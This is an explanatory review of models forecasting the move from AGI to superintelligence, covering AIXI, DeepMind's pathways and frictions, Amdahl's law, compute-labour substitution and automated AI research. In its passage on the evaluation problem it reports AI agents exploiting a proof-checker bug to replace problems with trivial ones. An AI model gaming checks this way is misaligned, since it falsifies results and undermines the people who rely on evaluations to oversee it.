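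In one example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the guess is right, the agent keeps both coins. With fair coins, the best guess is one, which wins half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one wins 18% of the rounds, while guessing two wins 81%. An intelligent agent would notice the bias and switch to guessing two.

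The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the agent's expected reward in that environment over time. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight.

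Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects this justification. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, under these weights, the score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text.

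A more basic problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the score is therefore "entirely subjective". Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language may matter in practice.

These objections have little effect on the definitions of AGI and ASI, because Genewein and colleagues use the score only as an informal guide and don't set thresholds on it. They matter more for Universal AI, because the choice of language affects which agent is the most intelligent possible.

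### AIXI and why no computer can run it

AIXI, the formal version of Universal AI, is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It begins with every computable hypothesis about how its environment works and what earns rewards. It gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability, using a rule that Solomonoff published in 1964. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted well and lowers the probability of the rest. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward, averaged over all the hypotheses.

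In the coin game, AIXI would consider both fair and biased coins from the start, and after many tosses in a row came up two heads, it would guess two heads. In games where it has to learn by trying things, it would explore as long as it expected the knowledge to increase its reward.

No agent does better than AIXI on average across all environments, if the environments are weighted as AIXI weights them, though a program designed for one kind of task might beat it at that task. AIXI also learns from data as efficiently as possible, in the sense that its method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average.

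No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every program that might explain its observations. Some of those programs run forever without producing a prediction, and no general method can identify all of them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI isn't even "limit computable", which means that no program can repeatedly revise its answer about what AIXI would do and always end up settling on the right one. It also shows that an agent only slightly worse than AIXI is limit computable, though nobody could generally tell when its answers had settled.

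The score is hard to use for the same reason. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, so a practical test is hard to build from it. AIXI therefore gives a staged model an endpoint, but nobody can calculate how far today's AI is from Universal AI, or how much of that distance an ASI would cover.

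The theory offers a modest argument for current methods. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge network to predict text is a limited approximation of how AIXI predicts, and that adding planning would bring the network closer to the full AIXI agent. If so, today's approach might reach ASI without a fundamental obstacle, but they call the argument incomplete and inconclusive.

### Four pathways to ASI

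Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. AI could advance along several of them at once, and progress on one could help the others.

**Scaling** means using more compute, larger models and more data. They estimate tenfold annual growth in effective compute, rounded down from 11.25, including 2.5-fold growth in spending. To illustrate this growth, they suppose that AI stops getting more intelligent when it reaches AGI, and that at that point there is only enough compute to run 1,000 copies. The table shows how many copies companies could run later if they used all the growth to run more copies.

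| Assumption | Growth per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays constant | 4.5 times | 4,500 | 91,000 | 1.8 million |
| Rounded estimate | 10 times | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Unrounded estimate | 11.25 times | 11,250 | 1.4 million | 180 million |
| Algorithms improve sixfold | 22.5 times | 22,500 | 11 million | 5.8 billion |

Instead of 100 million copies, a company could run a million at a hundred times the speed. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that growth on this scale would amount to ASI, even if each copy stayed at human level. But their definition requires beating experts, and it isn't obvious that 100 million median mathematicians could prove everything that 20,000 excellent ones could. The argument is strongest for work that a group can divide into many independent parts.

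**New paradigms** are fundamentally different ways of building AI, such as chips that work more like brains or networks that learn mainly by trial and error from the start. Genewein and colleagues distinguish these from extensions of current methods, such as letting a model keep learning after its release. They think AGI will require some of these extensions. They consider true paradigm shifts almost impossible to predict. A new method may prove useful only at a large scale, which makes it expensive to discover, especially if existing chips and software don't suit it.

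**Collectives** are groups of AI agents that achieve more together than any member could alone, as companies and research institutes do. People might design them, or they might emerge from markets in which agents buy and sell services. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But larger groups take more effort to coordinate. Human groups also benefit from members with different skills and ideas, so it is unclear how much a group of nearly identical copies would gain. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson faced the same objection over their copied researchers.

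**Recursive improvement** is AI helping to build better AI. Genewein and colleagues compare three forms of it to ways humans became more capable. In the first, which resembles genetic evolution, AI improves the code and hardware of its successors. In the second, which resembles culture, AI produces proofs, software and other data that later systems can use or learn from. The third is specialisation, which frees resources that a group can invest in further specialisation. For example, even with plenty of physics books, Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food.

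Of the four pathways, only scaling has enough of a record for forecasters to extrapolate. The models from Davidson and the AI Futures Project depend heavily on recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues say there is no historical precedent for modeling recursive improvement, and they think it could lead to explosive growth, die out quickly, or do anything in between.

### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues also discuss seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, and possible ways around each.

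| Friction | Pathways it would slow most | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of training data | Scaling, recursive improvement | Simulations and data made by AI |
| Cost of chips, energy and materials | Scaling, collectives | Greater efficiency and revenue from AI |
| Limits of the current method | Scaling | Gradual additions to the method |
| Research getting harder | New paradigms, recursive improvement | Large numbers of AI researchers |
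| Abstraction barrier | Scaling, recursive improvement | Learning from raw data and experiments |
| Evaluation problem | Scaling, recursive improvement | Automatic or open-ended tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | All four | Economic and military competition |

**Training data.** Developers may run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can get worse, but Google DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how to avoid this. It learned chess and Go by searching for better moves than its network would have chosen without searching, then training the network on the results. Language models could do something similar by thinking for longer and learning from their best answers. But AlphaZero could rely on the rules of the game to determine who won, and even its progress eventually levelled off.

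If progress depends on ever more compute, AI may not bring in enough revenue to justify the expense. Moving data between chips could also become a bottleneck, so that each added chip helps less. If better algorithms drive progress instead, cost may hardly matter.

Today's models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and attackers can make them ignore their instructions. These problems have diminished as developers have added new kinds of training and tools. Genewein and colleagues can't tell whether that will continue or whether some of the problems are inherent in the current method of training on large, fixed datasets.

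**Harder research.** The eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites for computer chips took more than four decades. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could match that increase much faster. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, or after 23 months if it didn't increase its spending. This comparison covers only the thinking involved in research, not the experiments.

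**The abstraction barrier.** Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, argues that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form truly new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, AI would have to discover concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world, which would limit recursive improvement to the speed of experiments.

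Nobody can run this test as described, because there isn't nearly enough text from before Newton. AI's recent success in proving new theorems doesn't settle the question either, since a proof can be new without requiring new concepts. Even if the barrier kept each AI near human level, it wouldn't necessarily prevent ASI, because a large collective of AIs might still surpass any human organisation.

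Developers need to measure whether a change has made an AI better, which gets harder once the AI surpasses the people who write and grade its tests. Capable AI may also find ways to cheat. In one case study, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and staged a boycott. They had no power to stop the others, but their objections suggest that AI could help supervise other AI systems.

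The evaluation problem affects the definition of ASI too. Nobody is going to hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years to provide a comparison, so people might build an ASI without immediately recognising it.

Governments might deliberately slow AI progress after a serious accident or a public backlash. Competition between companies and countries makes this harder, and Genewein and colleagues say that effective international rules may be unrealistic. They also assume that researchers will keep advanced AI safe enough for people to continue using it. They admit this is a big assumption, and that progress could slow if it is wrong, because companies couldn't make good use of AI researchers they were unable to control.

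### Limits on any intelligence

An ASI would also face limits that no amount of research could remove. Information can't travel faster than light, erasing it takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a limited amount of it. Building things takes time and materials, and so do experiments too complicated to simulate, such as many involving living organisms. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so some events will remain unpredictable.

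Other limits come from mathematics. Some problems need more computation than any practical machine could do. Others have no general solution, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, which is also why AIXI is incomputable.

Theorists can infer little from limits like these about what an ASI could achieve. Perfect chess, for example, would require searching far more positions than even a very advanced computer could handle, but chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly. To rule out an ability, theorists would have to show that a problem has no good approximate solution either, and they know much less about the limits of approximation. They can also be wrong about which problems are hard. Genewein and colleagues cite an October 2026 paper in which Anthropic's Claude gives an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science, that is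 faster than a widely held conjecture allows.

For similar reasons, they don't try to predict whether an ASI could cure all diseases or make fusion power practical. But they conclude that the limits leave plenty of room for AI to surpass human ability. Computers can already take in several books in seconds, and a company can copy an AI along with everything it has learned. These advantages grow with more compute, while human brains stay the same.

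### Why AI is unlikely to stop at human level

Genewein and colleagues think it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level. That would require several of the frictions to block progress completely at about the same point, and collectives might continue to improve even if individual models didn't. They think it more likely, though with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass through it fairly smoothly to a weak form of ASI.

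This is a good argument against AI stopping near human level by coincidence, but the abstraction barrier would be a reason for it to stop there, because its training data comes from humans. Genewein and colleagues accept that the barrier somewhat supports the idea of a plateau near human level. Their reply then depends on collectives of AI agents. Researchers have begun to study how these collectives perform as they grow, but it is still unclear which kinds of problems a larger group can solve better than its members could alone.

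Google DeepMind's researchers don't forecast when ASI will arrive, but they say that reaching it "within the next decade or two cannot easily be dismissed". They expect a smooth transition from AGI to ASI only if there is no intelligence explosion, which they can't rule out and which could make the transition much faster. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who do model such acceleration, expect far earlier dates.

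Genewein and colleagues suggest that AGI may more realistically lead to a series of transformations than to the single one people often imagine, because AI would continue to improve after AGI and bring breakthroughs in different fields at different times. Mathematics might change early, for example, and medicine later, because new treatments must be tested on patients. Some of these changes could happen even if the best models stopped improving, because cheaper computing would make existing AI available for far more work. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialisation".

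## How the models differ on automated research

Cheaper computing could bring many of these changes even if AI never helped to improve itself. The fast takeoffs in the other models depend on automated researchers making AI research many times faster. The table compares each model's assumptions about automated researchers.

| Model | What AI automates | What people still do | Does compute limit experiments? | Does compute grow during takeoff? | What decides whether progress accelerates |
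|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | Computer science, once machines match scientists | Work alongside the machines | No | Yes, at constant spending | Whether a larger community keeps making computing cheaper |
| Chalmers | The design of each new generation of AI | Nothing essential after AI+ | No | Not specified | Whether more intelligence brings proportionately better design |
| Bostrom | Over half of the AI's improvement after the crossover | A shrinking remainder | No | Possibly, but not as a separate input | How design effort grows compared with recalcitrance |
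| Davidson | 20% of cognitive tasks, rising to 100% | The tasks AI can't do yet | Yes | Yes | Returns to software and hardware research |
| GATE | A rising share of tasks across the economy | The remaining tasks | Not separately, since money buys research | Yes, as the planner invests | Reinvested output, set against the cost of rapid expansion |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Coding, then all research, then all cognitive work | Choose and interpret experiments until the SAR | Only within the estimated speedups | No | How fast the speedup rises compared with the human-only time |
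| AI Futures Model | Coding, then research taste | Direct the research until the SAR | Yes | Yes | Whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find |
| Google DeepMind's pathways | Unspecified parts of AI research | Unspecified | Discussed, without equations | Yes, about 3.75-fold a year | Which frictions turn out to matter |

Solomonoff, Chalmers and Bostrom do not treat experiments as a separate input, so in their models more or better thinkers always mean faster progress. Davidson and the AI Futures Project include the chips that experiments need, but also let the supply of chips grow. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for scarce chips when they estimate AI 2027's speedups, but then hold computing power fixed, so nothing else in their forecast can restart software progress if it stalls.

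Nearly all the quantitative models assume that enough automated labour would make research much faster. Forecasters have answered only some of the good objections to this assumption.

### The Amdahl's law objection

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole job gains when one part of it gets faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the formula as

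$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

where f is the share of the time that goes into the part, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole job. If coding is half the work of AI research, even infinitely fast coding can only double the pace.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding 100 times as fast | Coding infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
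| 50% | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 96% | 20 times | 25 times |

Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder (SC) would make coding about 100 times as fast and research 5 times as fast. By this formula, coding would have to take up 81% of research time. For the later 2,000-fold speedup, AI would have to accelerate at least 99.95% of the work.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog post about AI 2027, points out that software engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, which makes a share of 81% look high.

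The formula assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that abundant coding would change the experiments themselves. As an invented example, suppose a team spends five days coding an experiment and five days running it. If coding takes almost no time, the team finishes twice as many experiments as before. If the AI also halves the compute each one needs, the team finishes four times as many. If bugs used to ruin one experiment in five but now ruin none, the team gets five times as many useful results.

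Some of these savings are easy to believe. In 2025, AI companies often left medium-sized experiments running overnight with nobody watching. An AI could watch them all and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. A company could also shift effort to work that needs few chips, such as building elaborate tools around a finished model.

The gain from concentrating compute on one team is harder to accept, because the other teams would have to stop. The company gains only to the extent that this team's project is worth more than the projects that stop. This is the largest effect Kokotajlo and Lifland count for an SC, and without it their combined estimate of 5.8 would fall to about 2.7.

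They also argue that better choices can make up for slow work. If an AI chose experiments from which researchers learned three times as much, progress would triple even if people still wrote the code at their old speed. But choosing experiments well isn't part of the definition of an SC, so this argument better supports the speedups for later milestones. It also leaves out work such as collecting data, designing tests and managing large training runs, which better-chosen experiments may not shorten.

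Second Thoughts gives an example of how AI might speed up research by a factor of about 2,500, roughly the scenario's final figure. AI would choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that used to waste half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the compute. These gains multiply to 2,500, though each alone would be a remarkable achievement.

Some versions of the objection misread the milestones. An SC writes the code for experiments and also runs and monitors them. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does everything that human researchers do, so by definition no task left to humans can slow it down. If 1% of the work stayed at human speed, research could never go more than 100 times as fast. But the 2025 definition requires an SAR to do that 1% 30 times as fast too, which raises the limit to 3,000 times. Someone who expects a few tasks to be hard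 to automate should therefore expect the SAR to arrive later, not to provide only a small speedup once it exists.

Before the SAR, the limit depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones argues that three things determine how much AI accelerates any field: the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI that does more work per chip from AI that can do more kinds of work. Doing more work per chip brings research closer to the limit, while taking over more kinds of work raises the limit. For example, if the human share falls from 20% to 10%, the limit in the simple formula rises from 5 to 10.

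The human share of research work is already falling quickly at Anthropic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no other help, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI, which suggests that AI also speeds up the other 74%.

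### Can labour replace compute?

An SAR would remove the human bottleneck but still need chips. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it to combine research compute, K, and research labour, L, into total research effort, F:

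$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on compute. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and a company keeps the same chips while AI multiplies its labour.

| Value of σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | No limit |
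| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

When σ is 0.5, the result is the same as Amdahl's law for a job that is half labour. Whenever σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research, but the limit can be high. The AI Futures Model's setting for combining experiment compute with coding labour corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, which is why its forecasters can believe that unlimited coding labour might make research 20 times as fast.

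The value of σ also affects whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. If σ is above 1, thinking can eventually replace chips, and an explosion is possible if r, the return on research effort, is above 1. If σ is 1 and thinking and chips have equal weights, r has to be above 2, because only half of the effort comes from the input that AI multiplies. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits total effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

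They estimated σ from 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred it from how companies respond to prices. If computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay and companies then use much more of it per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other.

The first calculation uses computing power itself as the input. Computing power became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought so much more of it that staff made up a smaller share of their costs. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that if pay doubled relative to the price of computing power, companies would use about six times as much of it per employee.

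Their second calculation treats near-frontier experiments, which are trial runs on the scale of a company's largest models, as the input. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to pay, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. Staff still made up a shrinking share of costs, which suggests that companies couldn't use people in place of the increasingly expensive experiments. The estimate is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

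The two calculations reach opposite conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are good enough, cheaper computing lets a company run more of them. If experiments have to be near frontier scale, each one takes more compute as the models grow. More efficient algorithms don't help in that case, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same proportion.

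Better predictions of large-scale results from small trials would help. If researchers could learn as much from a trial with a thousandth of the compute as from a full-sized one, they could run a thousand times as many. A one-off gain wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion, but AI that kept finding ways to use smaller trials could get around the bottleneck. This is the strongest form of Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument about smaller experiments, and it requires a continuing improvement that nobody has measured.

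The data are too weak to decide between the two calculations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. After the second calculation adjusts for training compute, the only changes left are in the number of employees, so its result is weak evidence of how companies use experiments. The ratio is also doubtful, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

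The first result is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the second estimate is below 1, the threshold that matters for an explosion, though too close to it to show which side the true value is on.

Past data may also understate what a company could do with vastly more labour. The AI Futures Project suggests that such a company would move to kinds of research that need less compute. No company has had enough researchers to make that worthwhile on a large scale.

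### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive and try a different approach. They ask how much more research a company gets done each time its AI improves, without specifying how labour and compute combine. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no staff or training compute. This requires the product of three numbers to be above 1:

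- **The return to research** compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, which gives 1.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- **The response of research to capability** is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. This is the unknown.

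The third number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its coding tool in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over that period, as their survey answers suggested, the gain was about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

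Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would already exceed it. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

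Later survey answers suggest a higher return, since the speedup that Anthropic's staff reported tripled between April and October 2026. If the index rose seven or eight points in that time, matching its recent pace of 15 a year, the speedup grew by roughly 16% per point. But Anthropic's models may have improved faster than that, which would lower the figure. A speedup of people's own work also overstates the gain in research as a whole.

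Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, consider what would happen after full automation. They use estimates of r from three areas of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three ranges extend below 1. If r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months.

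This calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, where λ measures how well extra effort pays off at one moment. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, since most models assume that researchers partly get in each other's way. The likely explanation, which Chan and colleagues raise themselves, is that compute grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates attribute progress from compute to researchers. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. If this misattribution also makes r too high, there might be no acceleration at all.

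Compute could also become a bottleneck in training, because some algorithms, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, work much better at large scale. But researchers may have favoured such methods because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have reason to look for other methods.

### Delays that more researchers can't remove

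Some steps in research have to happen one after another. If an improvement takes ten two-day experiments, each depending on the result of the last, it takes at least 20 days however many researchers work on it. Better researchers might need only five experiments.

The usual growth models don't limit how much research can happen in parallel. The parameter λ reduces the benefit of extra researchers, but unlimited researchers still produce unlimited progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit. With that limit, evidence that r is above 1 isn't enough to predict an explosion. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested the usual models only against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an explosion. According to a LessWrong post with the same title as the Epoch AI paper, the limit doesn't apply to economic growth from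 robots that build more robots, since two factories can work at the same time.

The longest single delay is probably training, which can take three months or more for a leading model. AI 2027's takeoff forecast gives about two months for the last stage, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence. A company couldn't finish a three-month training run in that time, so it would have to improve its existing models or train new ones much faster.

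Developers can partly work around the time it takes to train a new model. They already improve finished models with further training and better tools, and more efficient methods can shorten a training run. If efficiency rose fourfold, a company could train a model as good as its last one in about three weeks instead of three months. It could instead spend the full three months training a much better model, but then the run would be no shorter. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far these workarounds can go.

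Training time is a stronger objection to a takeoff of weeks than to one of a year or two. Four three-month runs fit into a year, and each could use everything the automated researchers had learned since the previous one.

### Broad automation instead of automated research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, dispute the focus on automated research. They expect most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise their case in three parts. First, research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in output per hour worked, and most of the rest comes from giving each worker more equipment and other capital.

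They also think r is close to or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data. Even if r began above 1, it would soon fall, and software efficiency would grow less than tenfold before the explosion ended. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, that is less than a year of progress. Finally, research requires such a wide range of abilities that AI might automate it only after most other jobs.

Kokotajlo and Lifland largely accept the first point, about where the value comes from, but reply that research could still quickly produce enormous new abilities, which companies would then use elsewhere. The disagreement about r is harder to settle because it depends on the same missing data on compute, and also on the upper limit on software efficiency. By default, Epoch AI's GATE model allows software to become at most 10,000 times as efficient, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model.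 With the lower limit, even a strong explosion would end after about four years' worth of progress.

Recent evidence counts against the last point. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that AI companies would automate AI research early because they have a strong incentive, plenty of data on their own work, and tasks that need no physical skill. By May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Coding is only part of research, but AI is changing AI companies before most others.

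Cunningham and colleagues combine the two views. They add an economic loop to the research loop, with AI revenue paying for more chips and data, and show that the two together can produce acceleration when neither would alone. The economic loop is slower because it depends on gaining customers and building data centres. If compute turns out to be the main bottleneck for automated research, revenue from broad use of AI may pay for removing it.

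### The "normal technology" view

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with no sharp break. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. Each moves at its own pace, and adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines laid out for steam power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI systems, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking them.

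Second Thoughts argues that developers need experience from real use to make AI reliable, and gives the example of Waymo, whose self-driving car project goes back about 20 years. The company once rented a car park in San Francisco next to two apartment buildings, where its idle cars gathered at night and honked at one another. Nobody had foreseen this problem, which appeared only when many cars were in use. In AI 2027, by contrast, AI becomes superhuman at everything from biology to business strategy with little practice outside the laboratory.

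One reply is that slow adoption elsewhere needn't slow down AI research. An AI company can start using a new model on the day it finishes training, and its staff know better than anyone how to use it. The jump from 1% to 26% of Anthropic's research work in five months was far faster than the spread of electric motors. Most staged models also define their milestones by what AI can do, so their dates could be right even if hospitals and law firms took decades to adopt it. Slow adoption would still affect those dates indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

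The argument about experience is harder to answer. Lifland replies that large coding projects require the same kind of judgement as messier jobs, such as deciding how to approach a problem or noticing that a plan isn't working, so AI that learns this from code should be able to use it elsewhere. This may be true of planning and management, but judgement can't replace facts that nobody has collected, such as how patients respond to a new drug.

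Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities. They think these are more likely to accelerate in the near term, in areas such as software and mathematics where a computer can check the answer. In that case, the stages up to the SAR could go roughly as the forecasters expect, but the last stage, from superhuman research to superintelligence in every field, could take much longer. AI 2027 gives this possibility little weight because it assumes that much of the AI's research skill would transfer to other fields.

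## Where the models place the limits of human intelligence

The length of the last stage also depends on where it ends. AI needs less progress to surpass one brilliant person than to surpass a whole field of research, and forecasters use "superintelligence" for both. They set milestones by comparing AI with a typical person, the best individual, a large organisation of experts or all of civilisation.

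A hypothetical AI that equals but does not surpass the best human expert in each field illustrates how much this matters. The table shows which milestones a single copy of it would reach.

| Milestone | Human comparison | Does the imagined AI reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's human baseline | A representative adult with the tools of 2014 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's AGI | The median person, on most cognitive tasks | Yes |
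| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | An AI company's best researcher | Yes, if it is cheap enough to run |
| TED-AI | Top experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes, if it is cheap enough to run |
| Chalmers's AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent person | No |
| AI Futures Model's ASI | Twice as far above the best person as that person is above the median professional | No |
| Chalmers's AI++ | As far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse | No |
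| Solomonoff's milestone F | The whole computer science community | No |
| Google DeepMind's ASI | Tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years | No |
| Bostrom's strong superintelligence | Vastly beyond all of humanity combined | No |

The limit of human intelligence falls between TED-AI and AI+, because a TED-AI only has to equal top experts, while an AI+ has to be more intelligent than any person. Someone could argue that a TED-AI would also be more intelligent than any person, since nobody is the best at everything. Genewein and colleagues accept that such an AI would arguably be a form of superintelligence, although it doesn't meet their definition of ASI.

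The answers in the last column can change if a company runs many copies. Suppose Google DeepMind's group of experts has 20,000 members, who do 200,000 years of work in a decade. An ASI has to do better in a year or less, which would take at least 200,000 copies of the imagined AI working at human speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the fictional company in AI 2027 to have enough chips for automated researchers to do 1.5 million years of work a year. If the copies could divide up the work and didn't all make the same mistakes, they would easily meet Google DeepMind's standard. But no number of copies would meet the AI Futures Model's definition, which requires work of a higher quality than any person's. Google DeepMind's standard could therefore be easier to reach, even though it is based on a huge organisation and the AI Futures Model's is based on an individual.

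On some tasks, the best individual and the best group set the same standard. Genewein and colleagues use the best result that any number of people could achieve, including one person working alone. In chess, for example, a committee of thousands might play no better than the world champion, so the AI would only have to beat the champion.

### Nine standard deviations above the median

The AI Futures Model puts a company's best researcher about 3 standard deviations above the median and a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) about 9 above it. On a normal curve, about one person in 740 is above the first level and about one in 10¹⁹ is above the second. Finding one person above the second level would take about a billion Earths, even if all 8 billion people on each were AI researchers.

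No human population contains such a person, which is why the AI Futures Project imagines drawing researchers from parallel Earths. This makes the definition coherent but impossible to check. Real populations often stop following a normal curve at the extremes. The tallest man on record was 272 centimetres tall, about 14 standard deviations above average, which would be practically impossible if height followed a normal curve exactly. He had a disorder of the pituitary gland, so his height had a different cause from most people's. Extremely rare researchers might also differ from ordinary ones in ways we can't predict from the ordinary range, or human biology might set a ceiling well below 9 standard deviations.

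The unit also depends on how many researchers the company employs, because the best of a large group is usually further above the median. The table is based on Lifland's original estimate that the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and on the assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount.

| Researchers at the company | Best researcher | SIAR | How rare the SIAR's level is | SIAR's taste, compared with the median |
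|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 standard deviations | 7.0 | 1 in 700 billion | 19 times |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 51 times |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 11.2 | 1 in 3 × 10²⁸ | 113 times |

The rarity varies enormously from row to row, but the model uses it only to label the milestone. The last column affects the forecast because it determines how much faster research goes. It varies much less than the rarity, though a sixfold difference is still large for a milestone that is supposed to be a fixed point.

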